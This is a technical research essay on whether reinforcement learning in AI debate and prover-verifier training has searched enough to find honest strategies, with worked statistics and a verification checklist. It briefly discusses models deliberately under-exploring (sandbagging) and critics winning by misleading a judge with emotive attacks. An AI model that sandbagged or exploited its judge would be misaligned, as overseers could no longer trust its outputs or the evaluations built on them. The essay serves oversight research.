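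Training against the verifier also helped people check solutions. Given 45 seconds for each one, they judged the helpful prover's work faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as they had been before training, and far more of them were correct. A prover trained only to get the right answer was even more accurate, but its solutions became largely unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's lower accuracy a legibility tax.

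One suggested way to avoid the legibility tax is to have one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) does this by keeping the solver fixed and training a translator to rewrite its solutions into a form a verifier can check. Training was stable, and the solutions became easier to follow without losing accuracy, though the researchers have not yet measured this with people on a large scale. The translator has less to search for because it only has to present an existing solution clearly and faithfully, but it cannot supply the right answer if the solver never finds it.

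## Judge whether the search was sufficient

The insertion test can show that training missed an honest strategy that somebody has already written down. A developer also needs to know whether training has missed one that nobody has thought of. The usual evidence that it hasn't is that reward has stopped rising, but this is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Why a flat reward curve is weak evidence

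In the two-strategy example, suppose the honest line wins 90% of the time and the false argument 60%. If $p$ is again the honest share of rollouts and $\theta$ is its log-odds, expected reward changes with $\theta$ at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = 0.3\,p\,(1-p)$$

When the debater is honest 99.999% of the time, this rate is about 0.000003, because there is almost nothing left to gain. When it is honest 0.001% of the time, the rate is exactly the same, although honest play would raise its reward by 30 percentage points. The reward curve is equally flat in both cases. It is flat at about 90% in the first case and 60% in the second, but a developer who doesn't know that 90% is possible has no reason to think that 60% is low.

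*What Broke & Why* is less strict about plateaus and treats a run that levels off near a sensible accuracy as a success. It distinguishes this from a stalled run by whether scores still vary within each group of rollouts. In a stalled run, the rollouts in each group all start to score the same early on. This is reasonable advice for problems with an answer key, where someone can tell what accuracy is sensible. It doesn't help much with debate, because a critic that wins a third of its debates with a vague complaint also produces groups with varied scores.

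A plateau can also come just before a large improvement. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs in an invented puzzle language. The base model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions did not help. When the researchers instead rewarded the share of test cases passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no complete solutions. They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

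*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that this pattern can arise when training mixes easier problems with harder, longer ones. While the policy can't yet solve the longer problems reliably, most of its reward on them comes from lucky guesses, which teach it nothing. Once real solutions become common enough, it quickly learns to solve these problems reliably.

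Waiting longer isn't a reliable test either. *POPE* (2026) points out that training gets no signal from a problem while every rollout on it fails, however long the run. Changing the search is more informative. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose progress had levelled off after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per question. They continued training in two ways:

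| Continued training | Hours | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 |
| 16 rollouts per question | 134 | 62.02 |
| 512 rollouts per question | 98 | 62.62 |
| 512 rollouts per question | 174 | 63.03 |

The model could therefore do better than the plateau, though the gain was small. The larger search also used a higher learning rate, which may explain part of the gain. On a few tasks neither method made consistent progress, and Liu and colleagues suspect that even 512 rollouts were too few for some of the harder problems.

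### What an exploration guarantee would have to show

The exploration guarantee that Buhl and colleagues ask for amounts to a limit on how much reward each player is missing. For the critic, the missing reward is

$$\Delta_{\text{critic}} = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\sigma) - V(\pi,\sigma)$$

where $\pi$ is the critic's policy, $\sigma$ is the defender's, and $V$ is the critic's win rate. The maximum is over every policy that a model of this size could represent. The defender has a corresponding $\Delta$. In a zero-sum game, the two policies are an equilibrium exactly when both are zero, so a guarantee has to show that both are small.

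A search can only give a lower bound on $\Delta$, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. If somebody finds a critic whose win rate is 20 points higher, $\Delta$ is at least 20 points. If nobody finds one, $\Delta$ might be zero or the search might have been poor.

It also needs a reward that the developer can trust. Suppose honest criticism wins 60% of the time before a particular judge, and long, emotive attacks win 90%. A critic that has explored every strategy will choose those attacks, and a perfect guarantee of exploration would only show that it has found the best way to mislead the judge. Buhl and colleagues also argue, more generally, that more exploration need not lead to better outcomes if the reward function is bad. They expect the judge's random errors to average out over training, so a developer has to rule out systematic errors first.

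A model might also under-explore on purpose, and a guarantee would have to cover that case as well.

Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get robust exploration guarantees, and call this a major gap in their argument. They list several kinds of evidence that might help. UK AISI's research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, includes three of these as problems to work on: best-of-n search, a predictor of returns to exploration, and further training against a fixed opponent.

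### What it means to find nothing in 3,000 samples

The simplest search is to sample many arguments and look for a better one. If none of $n$ independent samples is better, then with 95% confidence the policy produces a better argument at a rate below about $3/n$.

| Samples without a better argument | Upper limit on its rate | Chance of missing an argument with a rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
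| 300 | 1% | 99.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 74% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5% |

A training run can sample far more than 3,000 times. In a million rollouts, an argument with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would come up about ten times, but 3,000 samples can easily miss it.

The limit applies only to how often the policy makes the argument. An argument that the critic makes once in 100,000 debates could still raise the critic's win rate from 33% to 85% if the critic made it in every debate.

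Longer training might also reach the argument gradually. Suppose the argument needs four moves, and the policy makes each one 5.6% of the time. The whole argument then appears in about 1 in 100,000 debates. If each move helps a little by itself, training can make all four more common. Once each is eight times as common, the whole argument appears in about 4% of debates. If the argument is rare only because of one strange move, there are no such gradual steps. In either case, the 3,000 samples would probably contain no complete argument, but a developer could count how often each move appears in them.

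The puzzle experiment shows how misleading a sample with no solutions can be. Sun and colleagues put the rate of complete solutions below 0.01% at the point when partial credit stopped helping. Even at 0.01%, 3,000 samples would have contained no complete solution about three times in four, yet the model was within about 500 steps of solving almost everything.

Three practical details can make the limit less reliable than it looks:

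- **Where the samples come from.** Training may have made an honest argument rarer than it was in the base model. The developer should sample from the base model and from earlier checkpoints too.
- **How many questions they cover.** Thirty samples on each of 100 questions make 3,000 in total, but for any one question the limit is about 10%.
- **Whether anyone would notice.** If ordinary complaints win a third of the time, about 1,000 of the 3,000 samples will win without being any better. The developer could replay each winner three times and keep those that win every time, which leaves about 37 ordinary ones. But an argument that wins 85% of the time would pass the first debate and all three replays only 52% of the time, so the real limit on its rate is about 0.2%.

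### Best-of-n search with a trusted model

Buhl and colleagues suggest taking a model that the developer already trusts, sampling $n$ attempts and picking the best. The improvement as $n$ grows estimates how much extra computation can improve the result. It also gives a lower bound on what the trained model should have been able to find with more training.

Suppose the trained critic wins 33% of debates, and a smaller trusted model wins 50% when it picks the best of 64 critiques. The trained critic's win rate is then at least 17 points lower than it could be. The developer needs to pick the critique with one set of verdicts and score it with another, or luck will inflate the result. If the trusted model wins only 30%, the developer has learned very little, because the trained critic may be missing arguments that the smaller model can't make at all. A search with $n = 64$ will also usually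 miss arguments that the smaller model can make but produces much less often than once in 64 critiques.

Arcadia Alignment found that stronger critiques helped on some questions and not others, so a developer should report how much more search helps on each type of question. An average could hide a type on which the critic misses a lot.

### A predictor of returns to further search

Searching heavily on every question takes a lot of compute, so a developer could instead do so on a few thousand, record how much reward the extra search gained on each, and train a model to predict the gain on the rest. The model would measure whether the current policy resembles earlier policies that could still gain reward from more search.

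The predictor would be least reliable for the discoveries that matter most. If no search in its training data found a certain kind of argument, it has no examples of how much finding one helps. A predictor trained on ordinary plateaus would probably also have predicted no improvement for the puzzle-solving model at step 400.

The developer can at least check its predictions by taking 300 questions on which it predicts almost no gain and running ten times as much search on each. If none of them improves, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of such questions would improve under that larger search. The test doesn't show what a different kind of search would find.

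### Further training against a fixed opponent

In Buhl and colleagues' version, the developer freezes one debater, Alice, and trains the other, Bob, for longer. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, this is some evidence that she was already playing as well as she could.

This test can pass even if Alice is missing a much better strategy. Suppose Alice is the critic and wins 33% of her debates with a vague complaint. If the defender has already learned the best available reply to that complaint, training it further won't change her win rate. But she might win 85% by naming step 27. To find out, the developer has to freeze the defender and train Alice. The developer needs to run both tests because each one checks only whether the player being trained can improve.

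A gain in either direction proves that the pair is not at equilibrium. As with the insertion test, the developer then has to let the opponent adapt to see whether the gain lasts. If there is no gain, the extra training may have failed in the same way as the original run. The lack of a gain is more convincing evidence of equilibrium if the extra training starts from a different point, such as the base model with a new set of demonstrations, or uses much larger groups of rollouts.

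Kirchner and colleagues came close to this test when they trained attackers against fixed verifiers. If a verifier withstands them, that is good evidence about those attackers and that amount of training, but the attackers were trained to find dishonest strategies. A developer would need to search equally hard for honest ones.

### Evidence from inside the model

All of these methods can miss an argument that the model almost never produces. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a guarantee will need new techniques for examining a model's internal workings.

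One reason to look there is that a model can hold information that sampling never reveals. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three small open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones. When none of the samples was right, they added the true answer by hand. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

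A developer could try something similar on the forty-step proof by training a classifier on planted flaws and checking whether it picks out step 27. If the classifier finds the step but the critic never names it, the critic probably has useful information that it has not learned to express, and demonstrations should help. If the classifier misses the step, the critic may still be able to find the flaw by reasoning for longer. Gekhman and colleagues studied short facts, and somebody had to supply the true answer before the classifier could rank it, so the method won't find an argument that nobody has thought of.

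*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a simpler test that needs no access to the model's internals. It supplies the first token of the correct answer and lets the model finish. As a control, it also supplies incorrect beginnings of the same type that are about as likely. In a debate, the developer could start the critic's reply with "Step 27 fails because" in one run and "Step 12 fails because" in another. If the critic explains the case $a = b$ after the first opening but invents an equally confident objection after the second, it can explain the real flaw but can't tell where it is.

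Another approach studies how reward changes as the model's parameters move away from their current values. Buhl and colleagues suggest using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relates learning to the geometry of this reward landscape. They hope it could identify extra training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward, which would suggest that the search was unfinished.

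Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, have now extended the theory to reinforcement learning. In an idealised learner, the policies that dominate after $n$ rollouts are roughly those with the smallest value of

$$nG + \lambda \log n$$

where $G$ is the regret, or the shortfall from the best possible reward. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how complex the policy is. Suppose a vague complaint has a regret of 0.05 and a complexity of 20, while honest criticism has no regret and a complexity of 50. The learner prefers the vague complaint until it has seen about 5,100 rollouts, and then switches. (I made these numbers up, and a real training run would not switch so neatly.)

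The researchers tested the prediction on an agent looking for cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere else in the rest. The agent first learned to wander up and left, then to head firmly for the top-left region, and only later to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret dropped sharply and the estimated complexity rose.

The agent's intermediate strategies were simple, fairly successful and stable for a while, and the same is true of making a generic complaint about rigour. Measuring $\lambda$ could help a developer recognise that a policy is still simple, but it can't show whether a better, more complex policy exists. The experiment also involved neither a language model nor an opponent.

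### The worst-case objection

In the comments on UK AISI's forum version of the safety case, a reader objected that these proposals ask for too much. Suppose a model knows a password that the developer can check but could never guess. A guarantee covering every case would have to ensure that training gets the model to reveal it, along with any other knowledge that someone could verify. The reader concluded that in the worst case this "seems almost as difficult as being able to elicit arbitrary knowledge", which is most of the original alignment problem.

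The comment also raises a separate problem, ordinary search failure. A debate tree can be exponentially large, so finding good play may require extremely good exploration. The reader also expects debaters to keep getting stronger with more training, so a developer might never see a plateau and would have to decide how much skill is enough.

One author comes closest to an answer in the thread, in a reply to another reader. The author says that evidence of little further gain would count for something, but admits of the proposed methods that "we don't know yet if any of them will work". It helps that the safety case covers only systems that are not extremely superhuman, in settings where a few errors can't do much harm.

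The objection seems right about a guarantee that must cover every possible case. A developer can make a narrower claim, such as that no search of a stated kind and size finds a critic whose win rate is more than five percentage points higher. Testing that claim would catch many ordinary failures, though it would leave the password case open. The honest win rate on questions with known answers is a better guide to when to stop than general debating strength, which can keep rising as the players learn new tricks.

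### What learning theory covers

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk from April 2025, Pfau notes that training provably converges efficiently when the loss is convex. On a convex loss, any point that no small change can improve is the best point overall, so a plateau would be evidence of success. But neural networks don't have convex losses. Even the two-strategy debater at the start of this section has a non-convex loss, which is why its curve is flat at both ends.

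For games written out as a table, Buhl and colleagues cite a result about Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Computing an equilibrium takes time proportional to the size of the table. But a debate with four moves, each chosen from only 1,000 possible statements, has a trillion possible transcripts. An algorithm that has to visit them all is impractical, and a neural network trained on a small sample of them isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

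Singular learning theory does apply to neural networks, but Pfau said in 2025 that the field was "pretty far" from results that would rule out missed strategies. The 2026 work by Elliott and colleagues narrows the gap by bringing rewards into the theory, but it describes an idealised learner and assumes that the model can represent an optimal policy. It also requires the policies that collected the data to give some probability to every rollout a better policy might produce. An argument that those policies produce once in a billion rollouts meets that condition, but in practice the data will not contain it.

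### A checklist for three levels of confidence

Before relying on any of these tests, a developer can check whether they detect a strategy that is known to be missing. The developer trains a copy of the critic to avoid naming flawed steps until it names one in only 1 of 100,000 debates, then gives the copy to a team that doesn't know what has changed. If the team's tests don't detect that anything is missing, they are too weak. Passing is only moderately reassuring, because a suppressed skill is probably easier to recover than one the model never learned.

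A developer can reasonably say that training **found honest play**, for one role and one kind of question, if all of the following hold:

1. On questions with known answers, the judge rewards honest arguments more than the best false ones anyone has found, including false ones from models trained to mislead it.
2. The policy usually wins honestly on new questions of the same kind, and someone who knows the answers has checked its arguments.
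3. Lines written by people or stronger models don't beat it by more than a small margin. Detecting a five-point difference takes up to about 800 debates for each side of the comparison.
4. Training each player against a frozen opponent, from several different starting points, gains no more than the same margin.
5. The same tests detected a deliberately hidden strategy that was at least as rare as the ones the developer wants to rule out.

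Even then, the claim covers only questions like those tested. Extending it to questions nobody can answer requires separate evidence that honest play carries over to them, such as good results on harder questions that have known answers and that the developer kept out of training.

Training **probably found honest play** if the first three conditions hold and at least one serious search from a different starting point found nothing better, even if the developer hasn't run the search in both directions or tested the search on a hidden strategy.

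The developer **can't tell whether the search was sufficient** if the only evidence is a flat reward curve, a high win rate in self-play, or a few thousand samples from the final policy. The same is true if nobody has tested the judge, however thorough the search was. If any test finds an honest strategy that reliably wins more often than the policy's own play, the search was not sufficient.
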